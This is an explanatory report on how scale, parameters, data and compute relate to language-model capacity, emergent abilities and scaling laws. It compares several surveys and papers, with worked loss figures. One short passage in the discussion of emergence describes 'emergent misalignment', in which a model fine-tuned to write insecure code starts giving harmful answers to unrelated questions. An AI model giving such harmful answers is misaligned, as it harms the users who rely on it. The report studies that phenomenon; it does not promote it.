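# Scaling, Model Capacity and Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: What the Surveys Say and What the Evidence Shows

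## Scale, capacity and the other terms needed

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. The usual explanation of why such models became so capable is that their makers built them bigger. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, revised as recently as March 2026) reports that scaling "can lead to an improved model capacity", and that models above a certain number of parameters "exhibit some special abilities" that small ones lack. The footnotes qualify this, saying that a large model is not necessarily more capable than a small one and that nobody has agreed on a minimum size for "large", because capacity also depends on data and compute.

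The claim needs more evidence on some readings than on others, because "scaling" covers several quantities that a developer can change separately and "capacity" has at least three meanings in the literature.

### What training does and what it costs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In a hypothetical example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

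The probabilities are computed from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. "Model size" means the number of parameters, N. In pre-training, the first and by far the longest stage of training, an algorithm called gradient descent compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. D is the number of tokens processed during pre-training.

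Gradient descent reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. If the next word is "all", the model above incurs a loss of −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If the next word is "that", the loss is 2.53 nats. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 2.30 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 10, the value for a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step. Lower is better for both measures. Jurafsky and Martin note that perplexity is an average per token, so the perplexities of two models that split text into tokens differently are not strictly comparable.

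Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

since each parameter enters into about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out the corrections. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

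*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, as its example of recent practice. By the same formula, training this model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is more than twice GPT-3's compute, for a model with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters. Which of the two is larger in scale depends on the quantity being compared. "Scale" on its own means parameters, tokens and compute taken together.

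### From outputs to a score

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. Most people care more about whether it can answer questions or write programs, which researchers test with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking. One of the most common is MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to medicine. The test program gives the model an input (the prompt) that contains a question and its four options and ends with the word "Answer:". It then checks which letter comes next. The score is the share of questions answered correctly.

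On a four-option multiple-choice test, a program that picked letters at random would score about 25%. This is the chance level, so a score of 26% is no sign of skill. When the model must write out the answer, such as an eight-digit number, chance is practically zero. Such tasks are often marked by exact match, so an answer with seven of eight digits correct scores zero. Scores can also be too high. MMLU is on the web, where models get training data, and a model that saw the questions in training will do better than its general ability warrants. Jurafsky and Martin treat this problem, called data contamination, as common to all evaluation on public datasets.

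The prompt also affects the score. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples before the real question, while zero-shot prompting includes none. If the examples help the model do a new task better, the improvement is called in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the model's parameters. Matarazzo and Torlone (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models*, find this surprising because pre-training only teaches a model to predict the next token, not to learn from examples. The model may be learning less than the term suggests. Jurafsky and Martin cite experiments in which examples with wrong answers still helped, and they conclude that examples mainly convey the task and the form the answer should take.

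Chain-of-thought means having a model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. A model may do this because a tester asked for it in the prompt or because a developer trained it to.

After pre-training, developers usually train the model further, which is called post-training. Instruction tuning continues with the same loss on a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses that receive rewards, and training makes the kinds of responses with higher rewards more probable. The rewards may be based on people's preferences or, in subjects like mathematics, on a program that checks the answer. Post-training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so two models of the same size can have very different scores.

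### Three meanings of capacity

Zhao and colleagues mostly use "capacity" to mean task performance, or how well a model does what people ask of it. They also call the loss a general measure of capacity, but warn that a lower loss does not always improve task performance. Most surveys use the word in roughly the same way, and in this report it means task performance unless otherwise noted.

Other researchers use "capacity" to mean how much information a model's parameters can store. Morris and colleagues measured this by training models on random strings of tokens, so that they knew exactly how much information each dataset contained and no pattern could help a model predict it. They then calculated how many bits were still needed to encode the dataset with the trained model's help, and subtracted that from the dataset's total information to find how much the model had stored. As the datasets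 grew, the stored amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted artificial facts instead, in the form "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", and estimated that models can store 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The two figures differ partly because they measure different things, random strings and retrievable facts, but both imply that storage is roughly proportional to N. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate the undisclosed size of commercial models from how many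 facts they can produce.

In this sense, a model's size does limit its capacity, and modern training data far exceeds that limit. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned above could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text takes up some 7 terabytes. The storage figure is a long extrapolation, because the models in the published list of estimates have fewer than 7 million parameters. Morris and colleagues found that when real text exceeds a model's storage, the model retains less about particular passages and begins to learn patterns that carry over to new text. Knowing how much a model can store is therefore not enough to predict how well it will do on a task.

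The remaining sense is representational capacity, the range of functions a network could compute with some choice of parameters. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, illustrate it with the formula ax² + bx + c, which can express any quadratic and nothing more complicated. If a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, the formula becomes the straight line x + 1, so this instance has only linear effective complexity even though the formula's expressive capacity is quadratic. They cite several studies in which trained networks turned out far simpler than their architecture allowed. Adding layers can never reduce representational capacity, because the extra layers could pass their input along unchanged. It is therefore close to a truth of logic, needing no experiment, that larger models have at least as much capacity in this sense as smaller ones.

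One sharp limit of this kind concerns parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a transformer (the layered network design behind most language models) needs at least two layers to compute parity for strings of every length. Their proof counts how many bits of an input would each change the answer if flipped on its own. For parity, all n bits do. For any function that a single layer can compute, the count, averaged over inputs, grows only about as fast as the square root of n. A single layer must therefore fail at parity beyond some length, whatever its parameters and however much data it trains on.

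A two-layer transformer can compute parity, but it may not learn to do so through training. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the parameters of such a transformer by hand, and it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits. They then trained networks with the same number of layers from random starting values, and none learned the task under any of the many settings they tried. Part of the reason seems to be that a small change to one crucial parameter ruins the hand-built solution, and the loss around it rises and falls so quickly that gradient descent has no steady slope to follow. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) makes the more general point that theories of what transformers can express do not account for what they learn in practice.

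The same gap appears in multiplication, a less artificial task than parity, along with a direct test of the effect of size. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The middle digits of the product are the difficult ones, because each depends on up to four pairs of digits in its own column and on a carry accumulated from all the columns to its right, while the last digit depends on only one pair.

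With ordinary training on problems and answers, a two-layer model got about 1% of products right, and it did no better after 60 passes through the data than after 13. About 81% of its individual digits were correct. It had learned the outer digits but not the middle ones, and exact match hides this partial learning because it requires every digit to be right. The team then trained the same two-layer architecture on examples that at first included the written working (for 12 × 34, the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum). With every pass they deleted a little more of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. That model got 100% of products right without writing any working. Two layers were therefore enough to represent four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training had failed to find the parameters. A third version, trained without any written working but with an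 additional loss for predicting the running sum in each column, reached 99%.

A 12-layer model trained in the ordinary way also stayed at about 1%, so the extra layers did not help. This is limited evidence about size, since 12 layers is still small, and Bai and colleagues mention a 2-billion-parameter model from another group that reached 95% after fine-tuning. Their result does show that, for this task, a two-layer model trained with a different method succeeded where a 12-layer model trained in the ordinary way failed.

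The format of the data can matter as much. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer model with 4.8 million parameters on the same problem, and it got 1% of answers right. With a space between neighbouring digits, accuracy was 89%. Three runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78%, differing only in their random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters). The 1% comes from a single run, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain why spaces help. Satariyan and colleagues favour the explanation that each space gives the model a free position in which to work out the carry for the next digit. However, spaces also lengthen the input, which allows more computation per problem, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

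### Better, and better because larger

Suppose someone had compared only two of these multiplication models, the two-layer one after ordinary training and a 12-layer one trained with the gradually deleted working. The larger model would very probably have scored about 100% and the smaller about 1%. A chart of score against size would have shown a large jump, but the difference in training would have caused it, not the difference in size.

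Comparing the scores of models of different sizes can show whether larger models are better, but not whether size is the reason. GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, but it also trained on more data and different data. Attributing the improvement to the parameters requires comparisons in which everything else stays the same, or at least in which the other changes are known. Such comparisons can favor the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues cite Chinchilla and Gopher, two DeepMind models with the same compute budget. Chinchilla had fewer parameters but trained on more tokens, and it performed better.

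Size can also be a partial cause of an ability. A one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, so a second layer is necessary, but Chiang and Cholak's two-layer networks still did not learn it.

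## What the surveys say

Most survey writers rely on other people's comparisons of models of different sizes rather than training such models themselves, so their conclusions can be no more reliable than those comparisons. The survey by Zhao and colleagues, now in its eighteenth version, covers pre-training, later training, prompting and evaluation, mainly for models with more than 10 billion parameters. Matarazzo and Torlone (January 2025) cover much of the same ground and add sections on medicine, finance and law. They also tested Llama models on school mathematics to see whether code in the training data helps models reason step by step.

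*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) is a survey of emergence alone. It dates from March 2025, but the current version is heavily revised and cites work from 2026. The newest treatment is a short section in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook from October 2026 on language models that act through tools.

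### Three abilities and an unknown cause

Zhao and colleagues have toned down their claim about size. In an early version, they called scaling "the key factor" in capacity and a large model size "essential to emergent abilities". They later wrote that larger models, more data and more compute "typically lead to an improved model capacity".

Larger models do not always perform better, and van Duijn and colleagues describe an exception. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. The prompt contains solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, followed by a bet whose outcome went against the odds. Small models perform at about chance, but models trained with roughly 10²² operations or more, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's training compute, do worse than chance. Presumably the larger models score worse because they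 are better at in-context learning and infer from the examples that a bet should be judged by its result.

Zhao and colleagues name three typical emergent abilities. One is in-context learning, which the largest GPT-3 model generally had but GPT-1 and GPT-2 did not. This ability also varies by task. A GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters could add and subtract three-digit numbers, but even the model with 175 billion did badly on questions in Persian.

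Another emergent ability is instruction following, the ability to carry out a new kind of task from a description alone. Instruction tuning gave this ability to Google's LaMDA-PT at 68 billion parameters but not at 8 billion or fewer. The last is step-by-step reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting improved arithmetic in Google's PaLM and LaMDA models with more than 60 billion parameters.

The benefits of instruction tuning and step-by-step prompting appear as models get larger, but the larger models still need the tuning or the prompt. These results therefore do not isolate the effect of size from that of the training or prompting method.

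The reported sizes are also approximate. Zhao and colleagues note in a footnote that PaLM was often tested at only three sizes, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. When they report that PaLM needs "at least" 62 billion to do well across four benchmarks, the true minimum could therefore be anywhere between 8 and 62 billion. They add that this minimum may differ between models and tasks.

They then contrast emergence with scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to scale. Loss falls predictably, with diminishing returns, whereas emergent abilities appear in task scores without warning and are "very profitable" once they do. Both can be true because loss and task scores are different measurements. Some task performance is predictable too, and Zhao and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that scaling laws accurately predicted some of GPT-4's abilities, such as coding. However, *From Approximation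 to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning by a different Zhao, Zhilin Zhao, notes that a scaling law may summarize what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the objection that all-or-nothing scoring produces the jumps, but they reply that users experience most tasks as all or nothing. Someone who wants a working program cares little which of two failing programs contains fewer errors. This is a good reason to care about all-or-nothing scores, but it does not show that anything inside the model changed abruptly.

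Zhao and colleagues compare a language model to a child to explain how steady growth and sudden abilities can coexist. A child grows a little every day, yet speech seems to come in stages, first single words and then simple sentences, which often surprises parents. They say that they offer the comparison only for ease of understanding and that no direct evidence supports it. It also fits the claim poorly, because a child is one learner over time and so is more naturally compared to one model during training than to a series of separate models of different sizes.

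The surveys say it is "still mysterious" why these abilities occur in large models and not in small ones, and that nobody has investigated the main factors in depth. The obstacles they list are practical. Pre-training costs too much for academic researchers to repeat it while changing one thing at a time, and the companies that can afford it often don't disclose details such as data collection and cleaning, which researchers would need to separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

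### What "emergent" has meant

The word "emergence" is much older than language models. Berti and colleagues trace it to the English writer George Henry Lewes, who in 1877 described each stage of evolution as "at once an emergence and a continuance". Its wide use in science owes more to the physicist Philip Anderson and his 1972 article *More Is Different*. Anderson argued that we cannot simply extrapolate from the behavior of a few particles to that of a large collection, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Life, for example, rests on chemistry and physics, but biologists need concepts of their own to study it.

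Ten years later another physicist, John Hopfield, applied the idea to neural networks. He argued that useful computation can arise as a collective property of many simple, equivalent units. His main example was memory. A network of such units can store patterns and recover a whole pattern from part of it, even though no single unit stores a pattern.

In this older sense, the word is of little use for distinguishing one ability from another, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer. Engineers can explain a car by its parts because they designed the parts to fit together. But the developers of a neural network design only its basic structure and training procedure, and its abilities develop during training. Every ability of a trained network is therefore emergent in this sense, even if the network is very small.

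From about 2021, a newer sense of "emergence" spread among AI researchers, in which abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Inspired by Anderson's article, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt wrote of "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". In 2022 Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Berti and colleagues call this the most used definition in the academic literature. Wei and colleagues add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability, and that performance typically stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random.

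Berti and colleagues also record a looser use of "emergent", which they describe as a tacit consensus in the media. It covers any ability a model picks up implicitly while learning to predict the next token, regardless of the model's size or whether the ability appeared suddenly.

Two invented cases show how far these definitions differ. Both use five models, each ten times larger than the one before. On a translation task, the models score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%. On an arithmetic task, they score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 80%, but a forecaster who had seen only the four smaller models predicted the 80%.

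| Definition | Translation, improving steadily from zero | Arithmetic, jumping as forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson: new properties at a higher level of complexity | Emergent, if the levels are single units and whole network | Emergent, on the same reading |
| Hopfield: collective computation by simple units | Emergent | Emergent |
| Wei and colleagues, absence then presence only | Emergent | Emergent |
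| Wei and colleagues, with unpredictability added | Not emergent | Depends on the method of forecasting |
| Loose use: learned implicitly in pre-training | Emergent, unless developers trained for it | Emergent, unless developers trained for it |

Anderson's definition gives a different answer if its "levels of complexity" are orders of magnitude of parameters and compute, as Berti and colleagues suggest they could be for language models. Translation ability that improves steadily with scale would then not count as emergent, because a straight line fitted to the smaller models' results predicts those of the larger ones. This reading fits Anderson's definition only loosely, because chemistry has objects and laws that particle physics lacks, while a model with 100 billion parameters can be the same kind of network as one with 1 billion, trained in the same way.

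CSET notes that Wei and colleagues' formal definition of emergence mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although they clearly intend both. By that definition, the abilities that professional basketball players lacked at age five would count as emergent, even though the players acquired them through many small improvements. Wei and colleagues evidently do not want such cases to count, because they warn elsewhere in the paper that coarse scoring can make small, accumulating improvements look like emergence.

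The arithmetic case is harder to classify. All four smaller models scored zero, so extrapolating their scores would have given another zero. The forecaster must have used other information, such as the share of individual digits that each model got right. Someone who reads Wei and colleagues literally could still call the ability emergent because extrapolating the scores failed, but someone who thinks emergence requires surprise would not.

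On that second reading, emergence depends on what forecasters know as much as on the models, so an ability could stop being emergent when someone invents a better forecasting method, even if no model changes. CSET raises a related problem. The finer measures that make past jumps look predictable came after researchers had already seen the jumps.

The loose use causes more confusion than the others because it involves no comparison between model sizes. Instruction following, one of the three abilities that Zhao and colleagues list, would not count as emergent in this sense, since developers train for it explicitly. Berti and colleagues say that they switch to the loose use when they discuss harmful behaviour.

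The surveys also cover "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have produced it in models with only half a billion parameters, so "emergent" here does not mean that the behaviour requires a large model, though it seems to grow stronger in larger ones.

### Where the surveys disagree

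*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) takes a position found in none of the four surveys. The comparison below includes it alongside theirs.

| | Does scale improve capacity? | Are the jumps real? | What causes them? | Are they predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Typically, though a few tasks get worse | Treat them as real and report the dispute | Unknown | Loss and some task scores are; in-context learning is not |
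| Matarazzo and Torlone | Yes, "disproportionately" | Yes; they say researchers agree | Larger size, and possibly code in the training data | Loss is; they report disagreement about abilities |
| Berti and colleagues | Often, but data, prompts and training goals matter too | Some are; other scores rise gradually | Several candidates, including falling loss, the mix of data and changes inside the network | Partly, over limited ranges of size |
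| van Duijn and colleagues | On most tasks | Contested | Perhaps the choice of score | Smoother measures are |
| Havlík | Yes, but size alone does not explain the abilities | Yes | Interactions among many nonlinear units | Practically impossible |

Matarazzo and Torlone make the boldest claims, writing that capabilities show "disproportionately positive growth" as models get larger. But a chart they reproduce shows the opposite, diminishing returns, with performance rising linearly as size rises exponentially. On such a curve, if going from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds five points, going from 10 to 100 billion adds only another five.

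Their statement that "researchers agree" about the jumps is also inaccurate. Berti and colleagues describe a continuing debate and report an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

Berti and colleagues think some jumps in performance are real and not just effects of scoring. In the revised survey, they no longer rest the case on scores alone. They adopt Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's argument that no curve of scores, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent. On this view, the most convincing evidence would be an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour and is simpler than the full list of parameters. If nobody finds one, "emergence" may mean only that observers were surprised.

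The surveys give the example of a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) of how models continue abstract patterns, such as ABA or ABB. In the models that do this well, some components in the early layers convert tokens into abstract variables, components in the middle layers work out the pattern in those variables, and components in the later layers convert the answer back into a token. A simple decoder could identify the variable with over 98% accuracy, even for tokens it was not trained on.

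Yang and colleagues found this arrangement in three model families, in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust form of it and did poorly on the task. Berti and colleagues conclude that the mechanism appears only beyond some threshold of scale or training data.

GPT-2 seems to have failed more because of its training data than its size. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, not far below the smallest successful model, which has about 2 billion. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the successful families from 2024, by which time developers trained even small models on far more text. Identifying a mechanism can show what a capable model does differently from an incapable one, but not whether size caused the difference.

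Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers these debates over scores and loss irrelevant and attributes emergent abilities to the nature of neural networks. Each unit is simple, but its output is not proportional to its input, and in practice the behaviour of many units together cannot be worked out from the behaviour of each. If the units were linear, any number of layers would be equivalent to one, and the network could not learn anything complicated.

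Havlík also cites a finding that changing a single starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a trained network as much as re-randomizing all of them. Havlík compares this sensitivity to that of the weather and concludes that nobody can predict in practice when a given ability will appear.

The conclusion does not follow from the sensitivity. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next year, yet summers are reliably warmer than winters. Similarly, each training run may be sensitive to tiny changes while the average over many runs is regular. Loss is regular in this way, even though the networks are sensitive. Small networks are also just as nonlinear as large ones, so the argument cannot explain why an ability would appear at one size and not at another. The argument does support calling every learned ability emergent in the older sense of Anderson and Hopfield, but few people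 in the debate deny that.

### How much independent evidence they contain

Matarazzo and Torlone's account of the three typical abilities matches Zhao and colleagues' almost word for word, with the same order, models and sizes. Both surveys also misspell the arithmetic benchmark SVAMP as "SWAMP". Their agreement on these abilities should therefore count as one source, not as two independent findings.

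Matarazzo and Torlone report that chain-of-thought prompting helps models above 60 billion parameters. Just after this, they say recent studies have shown that size is not a deciding factor in step-by-step reasoning, and they do not reconcile the two statements there.

The surveys base their accounts of emergence on a few old studies. For their three abilities, Zhao and colleagues rely on GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, models from 2020 to 2022, and the 2026 version keeps these examples. Wei and colleagues drew on the same three families plus DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Van Duijn and colleagues present emergence through two papers, the one by Wei and colleagues and a 2023 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who attribute the jumps to the choice of metric. Their section cites nothing newer on the question, so it covers the debate only as it stood in 2023.

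Readers also cannot easily tell what the surveys left out. Zhao and colleagues say they "thoroughly comb the literature", and Berti and colleagues call their review comprehensive and limit its main part to emergent abilities as Wei and colleagues define them. Neither description is detailed enough for someone to repeat the search. This matters especially for emergence, because a paper that reports a sudden jump is more memorable than one that reports a steady rise. Zhao and colleagues do warn that their history of the GPT models, which is based partly on interviews and blog posts, "can be somewhat subjective".

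Berti and colleagues' revision changed the evidence most. A summary table in the 2025 version lists only two papers on whether emergent abilities really exist. The revised discussion also covers experiments that repeat the same training run with many random seeds, controlled changes to the mix of training data, and statistics on thousands of published models.

The newer evidence is mixed. Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models began to learn a set of facts abruptly once model size or the share of those facts in the data crossed a threshold, and the change was visible even in the loss. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found only gradual and sometimes wavy trends. These findings could both be correct, because models on a public leaderboard differ in data, training and age as well as size, and pooling them would hide a jump that occurs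 at a different size in each family.

Parts of the revised survey still don't separate the effect of model size from the effects of other changes. Lu and colleagues (2023) found that, without solved examples in the prompt, models from four families did little better than chance on nearly all of 22 tasks. They concluded that most supposed emergent abilities depend on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues question whether this result still applies. They argue that later models are far better, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

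That score doesn't show where the ability comes from, which is what Lu and colleagues wanted to know. By the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developers had changed their data and post-training as well as the scale of their models. Such changes can matter a lot. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 13.4% and its o1 scored 83.3%. In their discussion of reasoning models, Berti and colleagues attribute the difference to more reinforcement learning and more computation while answering.

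## Scaling laws for prediction error

The strongest evidence that scale helps comes from pre-training loss, not benchmark scores. To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of models with the same design and text source but different parameter counts and numbers of training tokens. They then measure each model's loss and fit a formula to the results. This comparison is fairer than one between GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the researchers control how the models differ.

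### Loss as a power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When there was plenty of data, the loss depended on the number of parameters as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so each doubling of N lowers the loss by the same proportion, about 5%, and each tenfold increase lowers it by about 16%. The exponent was 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for compute, with the best model size chosen for each compute budget. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones.

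The formula must fail at some large N, because its predicted loss approaches zero as N grows, and a loss of zero would require text to be perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and estimated that their laws would break down at or before about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They had no solid theory of why the laws held, though theorists have since proposed several explanations.

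### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain how a text will continue. The second term is the additional loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the additional loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

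For a model with 1 billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 1,148, so the parameter term is 406.4/1,148, or 0.354. With 20 billion training tokens, D^0.28 is about 766 and the data term is 0.536. Adding E gives a loss of 2.58 nats, equivalent to a perplexity of about 13. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
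| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.580 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.162 | 0.536 | 2.388 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.354 | 0.281 | 2.325 |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.891 |

Going from 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens to 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 4,900 times the compute and lowers the loss from 2.58 to 1.94. More of that improvement comes from the data term, which falls by 0.37, than from the parameter term, which falls by 0.27, while E does not change.

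Each tenfold increase in parameters divides the parameter term by 2.2, so each successive increase lowers the error by less. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers it by 0.19 nats, but going from 70 billion to 700 billion lowers it by only 0.05. More parameters cannot fully make up for too little data, or more data for too few parameters. By this formula, a model trained on 20 billion tokens cannot get below 2.23 nats, however large it is, and a 1-billion-parameter model cannot get below 2.04, however much data it is trained on. The figures for the largest models are extrapolations, because the fit included no models with more than about 16 billion parameters.

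### Why the two laws recommended different models

Since compute (C) is roughly 6 × parameters (N) × training tokens (D), a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both, so the same increase in compute should go to about 3.2 times as many of each.

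For a fixed compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues advised training a very large model and stopping early, because larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this advice looks odd given Kaplan's exponents, since loss falls faster with data (0.095) than with parameters (0.076). But the data exponent describes large models trained on a limited dataset until they stop improving, not training under a fixed compute budget.

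Hoffmann's team tested the two recommendations at a budget of 10²¹ operations. The recommended model size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion under Hoffmann's. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

They blamed much of the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model does best if the rate has come down by the time training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there. This made short runs look worse than they needed to and distorted the estimated value of more data.

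Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested such explanations by reproducing the error. They copied Kaplan's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters, and got an exponent for N close to 0.88, which also appears in Kaplan's paper alongside the better-known 0.73. When they changed these choices and tuned other training settings, they got Hoffmann's result. One cause of the error was the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so a model with 50 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would finish training before the warmup ended.

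How parameters are counted matters because Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. One of their smallest models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters by their count, but its embedding table held another 6.4 million. For their 48-layer model, the table added only about 5%. Leaving it out therefore reduces the apparent size of small models by a much larger proportion than that of large ones, which bends any curve drawn through both.

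Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace a second discrepancy, in the exponent for loss against compute, to the same source. Kaplan's exponent was 0.057 and Hoffmann's was between 0.155 and 0.178. Part of the gap arises because the definitions differ. Hoffmann's exponent applies to the loss above the floor E, and Kaplan's applies to the whole loss.

Hoffmann's result has also needed correction. The team estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways, and the estimates differ more than their exponents for N (0.50, 0.49 and 0.46) suggest. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the method based on training curves gives 67 billion parameters and about 22 tokens per parameter, while the three-part formula gives 40 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter fits the training-curve method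 but not the published formula.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the data behind the formula and tried to repeat the fit, but could not recover the published constants. They also found the original paper's claims inconsistent with its description of the method. The worked losses above show how the terms behave, but they are not reliable to the third decimal place.

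The rule of 20 also depends on α and β being equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters from the formula and finds that it changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), which is constant only if α = β. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, forced the exponents to be equal when they refitted the formula to runs on another dataset, C4. Both exponents were 0.353, and the fitted constants imply 19.6 tokens per parameter at every compute budget.

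### Gopher and Chinchilla

When Hoffmann and colleagues wrote, most of the largest models had trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size, including DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

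Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, on three of the four common-sense benchmarks where both have scores. Megatron-Turing used about 70% more compute than Gopher, but the formula predicts practically the same loss for both because nearly all the extra compute went into parameters.

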